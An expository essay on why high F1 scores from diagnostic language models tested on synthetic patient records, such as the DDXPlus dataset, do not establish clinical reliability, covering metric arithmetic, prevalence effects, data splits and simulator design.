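# F1 scores on synthetic test sets and the clinical reliability of diagnostic language models

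## Diagnostic language models, synthetic records and the claim being tested

A diagnostic language model reads text about a patient and outputs one or more diagnoses. The text may be a patient's own account of symptoms, a doctor's letter or the transcript of a consultation. Real texts are hard to obtain, so many developers work with synthetic records, which are patient records, letters or dialogues that a program or another language model wrote and that describe no real person. They train the model on most of these records and score it on the rest. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive diagnoses that are correct) and recall (the share of patients with a disease whom the model identifies) in one number between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.95 are common. Whether such a score is a reason to trust the model with real patients depends on several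 assumptions that usually go unstated.

### What the model reads and what it returns

*DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset of about 1.3 million simulated patients, covering 49 diseases that involve cough, sore throat or breathing trouble. One of these patients is a 79-year-old woman with chest pain at rest. The pain feels like a knife, came on fast, is in the upper chest and both breasts, and rates 7 out of 10. Exertion makes her symptoms worse and rest eases them. She smokes, has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and has had a collapsed lung before, as have members of her family.

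Her record comes with two answers. The first is the disease the simulation gave her, a spontaneous pneumothorax, or a lung that collapses without an injury. The second is a differential diagnosis, a weighted list of conditions that could explain the findings: unstable angina 0.262, stable angina 0.201, a possible heart attack 0.160, acid reflux 0.145, pericarditis 0.091, atrial fibrillation 0.082 and, last, spontaneous pneumothorax 0.060. A doctor who commented on the case for the dataset's makers called the pneumothorax rare but possible at her age, and wanted more thorough questions about her heart. The reference diagnosis is the answer, whether a single disease or a list, that counts as correct when someone scores a model.

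Sadi, Khan and Saber (2024), in *Automatic Differential Diagnosis using Transformer-Based Multi-Label Sequence Classification*, built models that produce such lists from text. They wrote a first-person sentence template for each of the 223 questions about symptoms and history in DDXPlus, which turns a record like the woman's into a short report in a patient's voice. Their models score each of the 49 diseases between 0 and 1 and return those that score at least 0.5. For her, a perfect output would name exactly the seven conditions on the list.

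### Fine-tuning

Sadi and colleagues started from four existing models, BERT and three of its relatives, each with 66 to 125 million adjustable numbers (parameters). These models had already learned general English from large amounts of ordinary text, and one had also trained on hospital discharge summaries. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, describes fine-tuning in its glossary as adapting a model "for specific uses through further training".

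Training needs labelled records, which are texts paired with their reference diagnoses. The model reads a record and gives each disease a number p. The penalty is −ln p for a disease on the reference list and −ln(1−p) for a disease off it. If unstable angina is on the list, a p of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.105, while a p of 0.1 gives 2.30. After each batch of records, the training program adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty. Sadi and colleagues used batches of 16 and went through 47,979 records ten times. The procedure contains no rules about how the body works, so the model learns whatever regularities in the text predict the labels.

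Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's accuracy. In *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, Ahmed (2026) had a model with 9 billion parameters choose one of 24 diseases from descriptions of about 30 words. Fine-tuning for 35 minutes on one graphics card raised its accuracy from 65.00% to 95.42%. The macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all 24 diseases, was then 0.955. Two much simpler classifiers, which use only weighted counts of words and word pairs, reached 98.75% accuracy on the same test. Ahmed concluded that short descriptions with distinctive vocabulary cannot show an advantage for a large model. The origin of the 1,200 descriptions is poorly documented, and Ahmed does not assume that real patients wrote them.

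### Why developers use synthetic records

The most common reason for using synthetic records is privacy. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026) describe approval for research on patient records as often slow or unsuccessful, even though they work for NHS England, which runs the English health service. Removing names does not always satisfy the approving bodies. Language models also memorise parts of their training text and may reproduce them. For that reason, *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) used only synthetic notes to train and evaluate a model that assigns billing and diagnosis codes to clinical notes.

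Labels are scarce too. A clinician has to read a real note and decide what diagnosis it supports, whereas a generator (the simulator or language model that produces synthetic records) can start from the diagnosis and write a record to fit, so no one has to label it afterwards. In *Leveraging reddit data for context-enhanced synthetic health data generation*, the researchers turned Reddit posts into synthetic clinical notes and trained a model on them to detect low self-esteem. They postponed full validation on real notes because expert labeling would take substantial time.

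Synthetic records also help with rare diseases, because developers can generate as many cases as training needs. Sadi and colleagues, for example, had 718 simulated Ebola patients to train on. Synthetic records can also supply information that public real data rarely include. Fansi Tchango and colleagues found no public dataset that combined each patient's full symptoms, history, disease and differential diagnosis. Synthetic data can also be easier to share. Anyone can download DDXPlus and test a new model on the same patients as everyone else, which hospital records rarely allow. However, Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 59 biomedical studies in *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* and could confirm open access to the data or models in only 30.

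The two main kinds of generator are rule-based simulators and language models. A rule-based simulator, such as the one used to create DDXPlus, draws a patient's age, sex, disease and symptoms from tables of probabilities. A language model writes the text itself, usually from a prompt that gives details such as a diagnosis, a patient profile and a style to imitate. Of the 59 studies that Rao and colleagues reviewed, 78.0% produced text and 74.6% generated data by prompting a language model. Forty used synthetic data alone for training, and 15 mixed it with real data. The two kinds of generator can also be combined. Poulett and colleagues took basic patient details from Synthea, an open-source patient simulator, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the hospital notes. GPT-4o at first gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy, so the team had to assign allergies at national rates instead.

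### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide their records into three sets before training. The model learns its parameters from the training set. Developers use the validation set for tuning, for example to decide how large the model should be or when to stop training. They use the test set only to assess the finished model, and call it "held-out" because they put it aside before training. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) traces the standard definitions of the three sets to the statistician Brian Ripley, who set them out in 1996. DDXPlus follows this scheme, with 1,025,602 training, 132,448 validation and 134,529 test records according to *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark that draws on it.

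The division also has legal standing in Europe. Under the definitions in the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), testing data must provide "an independent evaluation of the AI system". Researchers do not always maintain the division. Ahmed had no validation set, so Ahmed scored the model on the 240 test descriptions after each of five passes through the training data and kept the version with the best result. Ahmed acknowledges that this makes the reported 95.42% somewhat optimistic.

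"Validation" can confuse readers who move between fields, because machine-learning engineers use it for the tuning step between training and testing. Medical researchers use it for confirming that a finished tool works, which engineers call testing. Walston and colleagues point to a well-known 2016 paper on diabetic eye disease in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which used "validation set" in the medical sense, although most of its authors were AI specialists who would elsewhere have called it the test set.

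Walston and colleagues also distinguish internal from external test sets. An internal test set comes from the same pool as the training data, typically by a random split, so its population is very similar. An external one comes from another period or place. The held-out records of DDXPlus are internal, since one simulator produced all three parts of the dataset. External validation in medicine also requires testing the finished model on real patients from a place, time or setting that played no part in building it.

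### Which data the model meets in training and in the test

A split shows how many records the developers held back, but not whether those records, or the ones used for training, came from patients. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, a survey of models trained on text written by language models, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) mark this distinction with S for synthetic and R for real.

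| Notation | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| S→S | synthetic | synthetic |
| S→R | synthetic | real |
| R+S→R | real and synthetic | real |
| R→R | real | real |
| S₁→S₂ | synthetic, from one generator | synthetic, from another generator |
| S→H | synthetic | written by people |

The S→S test trains and evaluates a model on synthetic records, while S→R trains on synthetic records and evaluates on real ones. R→R, which uses real records for both, supplies the baseline. Without it, a poor S→R result could be due to either the synthetic training data or a hard task. The cross-generator test, S₁→S₂, is stricter than S→S because the model can no longer benefit from one generator's habits of phrasing, but it still uses no real patient data. Apartsin and Aperstein regard S→R as the most decisive evidence that synthetic text is useful. They place it above checks on the text's fluency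 and factual accuracy, and on the variety and privacy of the collection as a whole.

Their survey includes thirteen case studies, covering material from ambulance reports to messages from cancer patients, and almost all of them are S→S. In one that directly concerns diagnosis, a language model rewrote 1,200 clean symptom descriptions for 24 diseases, adding digressions and repetition. FLAN-T5 was the best of four classifiers under heavy noise, but its accuracy fell from 97.1% on clean text to 87.1%, and both figures come from synthetic text.

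The clear exception is a study of questions that patients ask about their medicines. Two reviewers labelled 5,000 real forum questions as critical or general, and GPT-4.1 wrote extra critical questions for the training set, where that class was rare. Two fine-tuned models reached a macro-F1 of 0.90 on real test questions, so this test belongs under R+S→R.

The thirteen studies are not a representative sample of the field. They grew out of student projects in a course at the Holon Institute of Technology in Israel, and Apartsin and Aperstein chose them to cover many channels of communication. But Apartsin and Aperstein also report that most of the published work they surveyed tests models only on held-out synthetic text, as is true of the medical-coding and self-esteem models above.

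### The inference and its premises

Papers in this area tend to report a score and then suggest clinical promise. *DDxT* (2023) reports a mean F1 of 0.9949 for its transformer model in predicting the patient's disease on DDXPlus, and concludes that the model has the potential to become an assistive tool for physicians. Sadi and colleagues, whose models all scored above 97% F1 on held-out records, suggest that doctors could check their own differential diagnoses against such a tool, and that junior physicians might benefit most. Neither paper describes its model as ready for use, and Sadi and colleagues expect reliable systems to take years of research. Fansi Tchango and colleagues warn against deploying any model trained on DDXPlus before rigorous evaluation and a check that the data represent the population it will serve.

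In addition to the held-out test, Sadi and colleagues tested their models on 100 new cases, which they wrote with a doctor's help and which covered the same 49 diseases. The cases were written in the third person and in flowing paragraphs, with several findings per sentence and some symptoms that were absent from the training records. The models' F1 scores on these cases were between 61% and 70%. The cases were deliberately hard and describe no real patients, so 70% is no better an estimate of performance in a clinic than 97%. But the gap shows how much the score can change even when the list of diseases stays the same.

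A high F1 score on held-out synthetic records shows that a model is fit for clinical use only if six premises are true. If any of them is false, the model may still be good, but we can't conclude that from its score.

1. The F1 score captures the errors that matter. Leaving out a heart attack and adding a needless mention of acid reflux both lower the score, and the premise is that it falls roughly in line with the harm.

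2. The test records are independent of the training records. No information about them reached the model beforehand, whether through copies, close variants or decisions that the developers took with the test results in view. A breach of this condition is data leakage.

3. The test records resemble real records, in their wording, in what they include and omit, and in the mix of diseases. Any difference between the data a model trained or tested on and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift.

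4. The reference diagnoses are right. For the 79-year-old woman this means that a pneumothorax can produce the findings in her record, and that a competent doctor would draw up much the same list of seven conditions.

5. The tested task is the clinical task. In the DDXPlus tests of Sadi and colleagues, the model receives the patient's symptoms and history in one block and chooses among 49 diseases. *DDxT* likewise takes for granted that somebody has already collected the evidence.

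6. People do better with the model than without it. Doctors or patients who see its output reach correct diagnoses more often, or make better decisions, than the same people would unaided.

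## What an F1 score measures and how it changes with disease frequency

Every F1 score starts from a count of right and wrong answers. Suppose a model reads the records of 100 patients with a cough, 20 of whom have pneumonia. It labels 22 patients as having pneumonia, and 18 of those 22 really have it. It has therefore missed 2 patients with the disease, raised 4 false alarms and correctly left 76 patients unlabelled. Statisticians set out these four counts in a confusion matrix:

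| | Has pneumonia | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as pneumonia | 18 (true positives, TP) | 4 (false positives, FP) |
| Not labelled | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 76 (true negatives, TN) |

Precision is 18 out of 22, or 0.818. Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is 18 out of 20, or 0.90. Specificity is 76 out of 80, or 0.95. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.818 × 0.90 / (0.818 + 0.90), which comes to 0.857. The same number follows directly from the counts:

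F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 36 / 42 = 0.857

The harmonic mean of precision and recall lies closer to the smaller of the two than their ordinary average does. If the model labelled all 100 patients as having pneumonia, recall would be 1 and precision 0.20. Their ordinary average is 0.60, but the F1 score is only 0.33. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that the F1 score of a system that labels everyone as ill depends only on the share p of patients who have the disease. The score is 2p/(1+p), which gives 0.67 on a test where half the patients are ill.

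### True negatives and the cost of errors

The F1 formula does not include true negatives. If the example had 900 more patients without pneumonia, and the model correctly left all of them unlabelled, accuracy (the share of all answers that are right) would rise from 0.94 to 0.994 and specificity from 0.95 to 0.996, but the F1 score would stay at 0.857. Leaving out true negatives suits search engines, because users don't care how many irrelevant pages were excluded. In medicine, a true negative can spare a healthy person tests and treatment, so the F1 score misses part of the model's benefit.

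In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They use data from 894 real patients, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Counting an estimate of 10% or more as positive gives 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 296 true negatives and 20 false negatives, so the F1 score is 0.818. If benign tumours are the positive class, the same results give an F1 score of 0.763.

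The formula also weights false positives and false negatives equally, although the two errors rarely do equal harm. Surgeons who use the 10% threshold for ADNEX accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every necessary one, which amounts to treating a missed cancer as nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

Suppose two hypothetical models are tested on the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. Model A misses 20 cancers and raises 5 false alarms, while model B misses 5 and raises 25. Their F1 scores are 0.865 and 0.864. If a missed cancer counts as nine false alarms, the harm is 185 units for A and 70 for B. A variant called F-beta can account for this difference by multiplying false negatives by β² in the denominator. With β = 3, the scores become 0.81 for A and 0.93 for B. However, developers have to choose β before the test, and most papers on diagnostic language models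 use plain F1.

For example, in the ADNEX data the model's probabilities were too low on average, so Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated them, adjusting them to match the observed frequency of cancer. At the same 10% threshold, missed cancers then fell from 20 to 7, and false alarms rose from 164 to 269. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine false alarms, finding 13 more cancers is worth 117 false alarms, slightly more than the 105 added. The F1 score nevertheless fell from 0.818 to 0.756.

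### One score for many diseases

With more than two possible diagnoses, each disease has its own precision, recall and F1 score, so a paper that reports a single F1 score has combined the results for the separate diseases in some way. In this invented test, 1,000 patients each have one of three conditions.

| Disease | Patients | Labelled with it | Correctly labelled | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
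| Common cold | 900 | 903 | 890 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Pneumonia | 90 | 95 | 80 | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.865 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.333 |

Micro-F1 pools the counts of all the diseases before applying the formula. When each patient has one disease and the model names one, every mistake is a false negative for the disease the patient has and a false positive for the disease the model named. Pooled precision and recall are then equal, and micro-F1 is the share of patients diagnosed correctly, here 0.972. Weighted F1 averages the three diseases' F1 scores in proportion to their numbers of patients, which gives 0.970. Macro-F1 weights the three scores equally and gives 0.728. The model missed eight of the ten embolisms, which visibly lowers only macro-F1.

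Even "macro-F1" is ambiguous. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. One averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other, which *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) uses, averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the example, the second formula gives 0.798 because the perfect precision for embolism, which is based on two patients, raises the average precision. Opitz and Burst showed that the two formulas can give scores that differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank the same models differently.

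The F1 formula can also apply to a single patient when the answer is a list of possible diagnoses. *LLM-Driven Medical Document Analysis* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows a record whose reference list has seven diseases. The model returned four of the seven and nothing else, so precision is 1, recall is 0.57 and the F1 score for this patient is 0.73. Like the models of Sadi and colleagues, it used a cut-off of 0.5. With the cut-off at 0.35, it returned exactly the seven. Kang and colleagues conclude that the cut-off caused the model to miss the other three, but a lower cut-off can also add wrong diagnoses for other patients, and they give no score for the whole test set at 0.35.

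### The same model among different patients

The F1 score also depends on how common the disease is among the tested patients. Let p be the prevalence, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, and count every group as a share of all patients. The true positives are then ps, the false negatives p(1−s) and the false positives (1−p)(1−c). Putting these into the formula gives

F1 = 2ps / (2ps + (1−p)(1−c) + p(1−s)) = 2ps / (ps + (1−p)(1−c) + p)

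*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) equivalently expresses F1 as the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision. Suppose a model correctly classifies 98% of patients with the disease and 98% of those without it, and assesses 10,000 patients from four populations.

| Prevalence | Patients with the disease | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
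|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,900 | 100 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,960 | 40 | 160 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 500 | 490 | 10 | 190 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 100 | 98 | 2 | 198 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The model is the same in every row, but as the disease becomes rarer, there are fewer patients for it to find and more healthy people who can set off a false alarm. To keep an F1 score of 0.98 at a prevalence of 1%, the model would need a specificity of about 99.98%, or about one false alarm per 5,000 people without the disease.

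The people who build a synthetic dataset decide how common each disease is in it. In the training set that Sadi and colleagues took from DDXPlus, 1.5% of the patients had Ebola. A model with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.999 for Ebola would have an F1 score of 0.96 for the disease on a test set with the same proportion of cases. In a clinic where one patient in 100,000 has Ebola, its score would be 0.02, and about one in a hundred of its Ebola diagnoses would be correct.

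Other summary scores have the same weakness. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), a study of 30 medical image classification tasks, illustrates it with a classifier that has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. When the share of malignant cases drops from 50% to 10%, the classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely its labels agree with the true classes, falls from 0.70 to 0.56. Its F1 score falls further, from 0.84 to 0.59.

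*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) nevertheless describes F1 as relatively robust against imbalanced data. This is true in the limited sense that a model can get high accuracy, but not a high F1 score, by never diagnosing a rare disease. If 1% of patients have the disease, such a model has an accuracy of 99% and an F1 score of 0. But F1 scores from populations with different prevalence are not comparable.

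The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but in practice they may change too. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) argues that the F1 score still declines in a case where sensitivity falls and specificity rises as the disease becomes rarer. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which reports on a competition to detect early cancer in the oesophagus, says that prevalence varies with the season and with how a study selects its patients. It describes the usual ways of developing models as insufficient preparation for such changes. If a paper reports sensitivity and specificity for each disease, rather than only an F1 score, readers can at least put the prevalence in their own clinic into the formula.

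High F1 scores on tests with many diseases are still an achievement. If a test has 49 equally common diseases, each has a prevalence of about 2%, so an F1 score of 0.95 with a sensitivity of 0.95 requires a specificity of about 99.9%. The model must hardly ever confuse one disease with another. But everyone in such a test has one of the 49 diseases, so this specificity doesn't measure how the model performs on patients who have another disease or none.

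### Two published tables

A paper's accuracy and F1 score can be hard to reconcile without knowing what the researchers counted. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on DDXPlus to name each patient's one true disease out of 49. They report an accuracy of 99.81%, a precision of 96.54%, a recall of 94.34% and an F1 score of 94.81%. They consider the model suitable for practical use because of its high accuracy.

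The paper's formula for accuracy is (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN). With 49 diseases, this suggests that it counts each patient as 49 separate yes/no decisions. If the model diagnoses a patient who has asthma with bronchitis, it gets two of those decisions wrong and 47 right. When it misdiagnoses a share e of the patients, accuracy is therefore 1 − 2e/49. At an accuracy of 99.81%, e is about 4.7%, so about 95.3% of patients received the correct diagnosis. A model that misdiagnosed every patient would still have an accuracy of 47/49, or 95.9%.

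The other figures fit this reading. The harmonic mean of the reported precision and recall is 95.4%, slightly above the reported F1 score, so the F1 score must be an average over diseases. A macro average fits, but a weighted average is unlikely because weighted recall equals the share of patients diagnosed correctly, and the reported recall of 94.34% is too low for that share. If 99.81% of patients had instead received the correct diagnosis, the full DDXPlus test set of 134,529 records would contain about 256 errors. To lower macro-averaged recall to 94.34%, those errors would have to fall on diseases with typically about 90 test records each, whereas the average disease has more than 2,700.

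This interpretation also affects the comparison with earlier systems. Kang and colleagues list accuracies of 97.15%, 99.21% and 99.98% for three of those systems but do not state how the developers counted. If those figures are shares of patients, even the lowest is higher than 95.3%.

For the second task, returning the whole list of possible diseases, Kang and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.46% and an F1 score of 98.01%. With 49 yes/no decisions per patient, that accuracy means roughly one wrong or missing entry for every four patients. The F1 score is more informative here than some other measures because incorrect suggestions lower it, whereas a system can nearly always include the true disease if its lists are long enough. An earlier system, AARLC, included the true disease for 99.92% of patients, compared with 99.94% for the new model. But only about 70% of AARLC's suggestions were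 on the reference lists, and its F1 score was 78.24%.

The second table comes from the survey by Apartsin and Aperstein. In one of their case studies, GPT-4 wrote the complaints of patients arriving at an emergency department, and three models sorted them into urgent and non-urgent.

| Model | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.873 | 0.653 | 0.810 |
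| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.594 | 0.826 | 0.964 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 0.536 | 0.549 | 0.931 |

The figures for DistilBERT, a small language model, cannot all describe the urgent class. Precision equals F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1), so a recall of 0.594 and an F1 score of 0.826 would require a precision of 0.491 / 0.362, or 1.36. Precision cannot exceed 1, so the highest possible F1 score with that recall is 0.745.

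Apartsin and Aperstein call macro-F1 their main measure, so 0.826 may be the average of the F1 scores for the urgent and non-urgent classes, while the recall reported beside it may cover only the urgent class. The arithmetic works if about 6% of the patients were urgent, which would put the urgent-class F1 at about 0.67. The T5 row does not fit, because at that proportion its accuracy and recall would give a macro-F1 of about 0.73, so the table may mix two kinds of F1.

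On the same assumption, 1,000 arrivals would include 62 urgent patients. DistilBERT would miss 25 of them and raise 11 false alarms. The logistic regression, a much simpler model, would miss 8 and raise about 182 false alarms. DistilBERT has the higher F1 score, but the logistic regression does less harm overall if one missed emergency counts for more than about ten false alarms, which is a low threshold for emergency medicine. Apartsin and Aperstein note that this trade-off matters for a filter meant to err on the side of urgency.

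### Uncertainty near the ceiling

A model that makes no errors on a small test set may still have a true error rate above zero. If that rate is e, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1−e)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on e is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/n. For 333 cases without an error, the limit is about 0.9%, so the model may still be wrong about nearly one patient in a hundred.

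The limit for a single disease is much higher. If 17 of the 333 patients have a pulmonary embolism and the model finds all 17, its measured sensitivity for embolism is 100%, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 16%. If it missed one, the limit would be about 25%. Macro-F1 gives this disease the same weight as one with a hundred cases, so chance results in the smallest classes affect the score most.

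For ADNEX, tested on 894 real women, Van Calster and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.818, with a 95% interval of 0.792 to 0.843. They cite early advice to test such models on at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller of the two outcome groups. Researchers can seldom find that many real patients with a rare disease, but a generator could write 3,000 embolism cases. If the model got all of them right, the upper 95% limit on its miss rate would fall to 0.1%. That limit would apply only to further records from the same generator, and only if the cases were independent. Three thousand lightly reworded copies of 17 cases would add little information to the original 17.

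### The case against F1 and the case for macro-F1

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for models that estimate the probability of a disease or other outcome. Their first criterion was that a measure should be "proper", meaning that no model can expect a better score than one that gives every patient their true probability. Their second was that a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the consequences of errors correctly. Seventeen measures met both criteria, fourteen met one, and only F1 met neither.

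They demonstrated the first failure in a simulation of 2,000 datasets with 1,000 patients each. Because they had generated the data, they knew every patient's true probability of having the disease. With a decision threshold of 10%, a model that gave exactly these probabilities had an average F1 score of 0.500. A model that pushed the same probabilities towards 0 and 1, and so was far too confident, scored 0.562, so a developer who selected models by F1 would have chosen the wrong one. The problem disappears when the threshold equals the prevalence, about 30% in the simulation, but a threshold chosen for medical reasons will rarely equal it.

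Their analysis covers yes/no outcomes and models that output probabilities. Many diagnostic language models return only the name of a disease, with no probability to check. The objections about true negatives and the unequal harm of different errors still apply to these models, because those objections follow from the F1 formula.

Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, are less critical of F1. They developed their recommendations for medical and biological images through several rounds of surveys and workshops among 73 experts, including Van Calster and Collins. Classifying a whole image uses the same four counts as classifying a text. The group accepts F-beta, which includes F1, as a possible measure for an individual class. But it recommends several complementary measures, with separate results for each class, because a single figure for all classes can hide a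 poor result on one. Where some confusions are worse than others, it generally recommends expected cost, which weights the frequency of each kind of error by its harm. Using expected cost for triage requires someone to state how many false alarms are as bad as one missed emergency.

The best defence of F1 in this field is for macro-F1, which Apartsin and Aperstein call the right summary for imbalanced, safety-critical classes because it counts every class equally. It is better than accuracy or micro-F1 at exposing a neglected class. In the three-disease example above, the model missed eight embolisms out of ten but still had an accuracy of 0.972, while its macro-F1 was only 0.728. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) rejects macro-averaged F1 altogether. Recall is a share of the patients who have the disease and precision is a share of those who received the label, so F1 is a share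 of a fictitious group somewhere between the two, and averaging such shares over classes has no clear meaning. It is therefore hard to say what a macro-F1 of 0.728 means for a patient, though a low value is still a reason for a developer to look for a neglected class.

Macro-F1 gives every disease equal weight, regardless of how dangerous it is. A missed embolism lowers the score more than a missed cold only because there are fewer embolisms, and if embolisms were more common than colds, the missed cold would lower it more. Macro-F1 also penalises failure on a single disease less as the number of diseases grows. With three diseases, complete failure on one takes a third off the score. With 49, a model that never recognises one rare disease and is otherwise perfect has a macro-F1 of about 0.98.

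## How simulated patients are generated and why they can be easy to diagnose

An F1 score depends on the test as well as the model, and the people who build a synthetic test determine how hard it is, often unintentionally. DDXPlus is a useful example of how this happens because Fansi Tchango and colleagues described each step they used to generate its 1.3 million patients.

### How DDXPlus makes a patient

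The starting point is a knowledge base that belongs to Dialogue Health Technologies, a telemedicine company. It draws on more than 20,000 medical papers, and several doctors reviewed it. For each of 440 diseases, it holds how often the disease occurs by age, sex and region, and how likely each finding is in someone who has it. A finding here means a symptom, a risk factor or an item of medical history. DDXPlus uses 49 of these diseases, which involve 223 possible findings. The generator builds each patient from left to right along this formula:

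p(patient) = p(age) × p(sex) × p(region) × p(disease | age, sex, region) × p(findings | disease, age, sex)

The patients' age and sex follow census figures for the state of New York. The generator gives a quarter of the patients a recent trip to a random region and assigns the rest to North America. People can catch some of the diseases only in other regions, so for most patients the region alone rules these diseases out.

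The generator then draws one disease, normally weighted by incidence, the number of new cases per person per year. Eight of the 49 diseases lack complete incidence figures, so the generator uses prevalence for these, which Fansi Tchango and colleagues call a major limitation. Three conditions (colds and similar infections, viral sore throat, and anaemia) had rates above 100% and would have accounted for more than half of all patients, so the team capped every rate at 100%. It also raised every rate below 10% to 10%, because the generator would otherwise have produced hardly any patients with the rarest diseases. This floor helps explain why Ebola accounted for 1.5% of the patients that Sadi and colleagues trained on.

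These limits prevent a model from scoring well by diagnosing everyone with a cold, but they also make rare diseases much easier to recognise. Suppose a patient's findings are 100 times as likely under a rare disease as under a common one. If the common disease is ten times as frequent, the largest gap the limits allow, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the rare disease, a probability of 91%. If the common disease is 1,000 times as frequent, as it may well be among real patients, the probability of the rare disease is 9%.

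The generator then draws the patient's findings, using the probability of each one for the patient's disease, age and sex. It draws each finding separately, except those that the knowledge base makes dependent on another finding. For example, only a patient with pain can have a pain location. The average patient has about ten symptoms and three or four risk factors or items of medical history.

For findings on a scale from 0 to 10, such as pain intensity, the knowledge base contains only an average for each disease. The generator picks a value within three points of that average, with every value equally likely. If one disease has an average pain score of 2 and another an average of 9, patients with the first score between 0 and 5 and patients with the second between 6 and 10. The pain score alone separates the two diseases without error. Real patients with a usually mild disease sometimes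 report severe pain, but this generator never produces such a patient.

Synthea, the simulator that Poulett and colleagues also used, normally draws patients from modules, each of which describes the course of one disease as a series of steps with probabilities attached. *Leveraging Generative AI to Enhance Synthea Module Development* (2025), which used language models to write new modules, lists as one limitation that the method handles each disease in isolation, whereas real patients often have several conditions that affect one another. DDXPlus also gives each patient one disease to find, and nearly everything in the record comes from that disease or the patient's age and sex.

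One detail of the procedure makes patients harder to diagnose. Where a question has several possible answers, Synthea goes through them in order, uses chance to decide whether to include each one, and stops when it has enough answers. Fansi Tchango and colleagues put the least likely answers first, so the records contain more unusual answers. With three answers that have probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, the rarest appears in 10% of patients, compared with 2.8% in the reverse order.

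In the last step, the team ran each simulated patient through Dialogue's own rule-based diagnostic program, which returns a ranked list of possible diseases. They discarded the patient if the program had not finished after 30 exchanges or if its list did not include the disease that the generator had drawn. Fansi Tchango and colleagues write that a disease might be missing from the list because the program is imperfect or because the patient had too few findings to suggest it. Patients with too few findings are the ones a doctor would find hardest to diagnose. For example, a hypothetical model that correctly diagnoses 98% of 900 clear cases and half of 100 unclear ones has an accuracy of 93.2%, which rises to 98% if the unclear cases are removed from the test.

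### Ten findings that are worth three

Drawing each finding separately probably does more than any other step to make simulated patients easy to diagnose. A finding's likelihood ratio is its frequency among patients with one disease divided by its frequency among patients with another. If 60% of patients with disease A have a certain finding, and 20% of patients with any other disease do, the ratio is 3, which is weak evidence for A. When findings are independent given the disease, their ratios multiply, so several weak findings that favor the same disease can together be very strong evidence for it.

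If 49 diseases are equally likely, the odds of disease A are 1 to 48 before anyone looks at the findings. Ten independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of disease A, multiply those odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The odds become 59,049 to 48, or about 1,230 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%.

| Independent findings | Combined ratio | Probability of disease A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
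| 3 | 27 | 36% |
| 5 | 243 | 84% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 98% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.9% |

In real patients, findings tend to come in groups. Someone with a high fever is likely to have chills, sweating and aching muscles as well, and once a doctor knows about the fever, the other three add little information. Suppose the ten findings form three groups, and any patient with one finding in a group has the rest. The ten then count as only three independent findings, so the combined ratio is 27 and the probability of disease A is 36%. The record still lists all ten findings, but the right response is to order more tests.

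*A Causal Bayesian Model for the Diagnosis of Appendicitis* (2013) calls the assumption that symptoms are independent questionable, because two symptoms of the same disease often occur together much more frequently than the product of their separate probabilities. It also notes that diagnostic systems which assume independence have reached accuracies above 90%. That success doesn't justify using the assumption to generate patients. A diagnostic system's errors will show when it is used on patients whose symptoms are correlated, but a generator that assumes independence produces patients for whom the assumption is true.

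Correlation between symptoms can make diagnosis easier. Suppose two symptoms each occur in half of the patients with either of two diseases. Neither symptom alone distinguishes the diseases, but the pair does if the symptoms always occur together in one disease and never together in the other. A generator that draws symptoms independently loses this clue. In the common case where several symptoms share one underlying cause, however, treating them as independent overstates the evidence.

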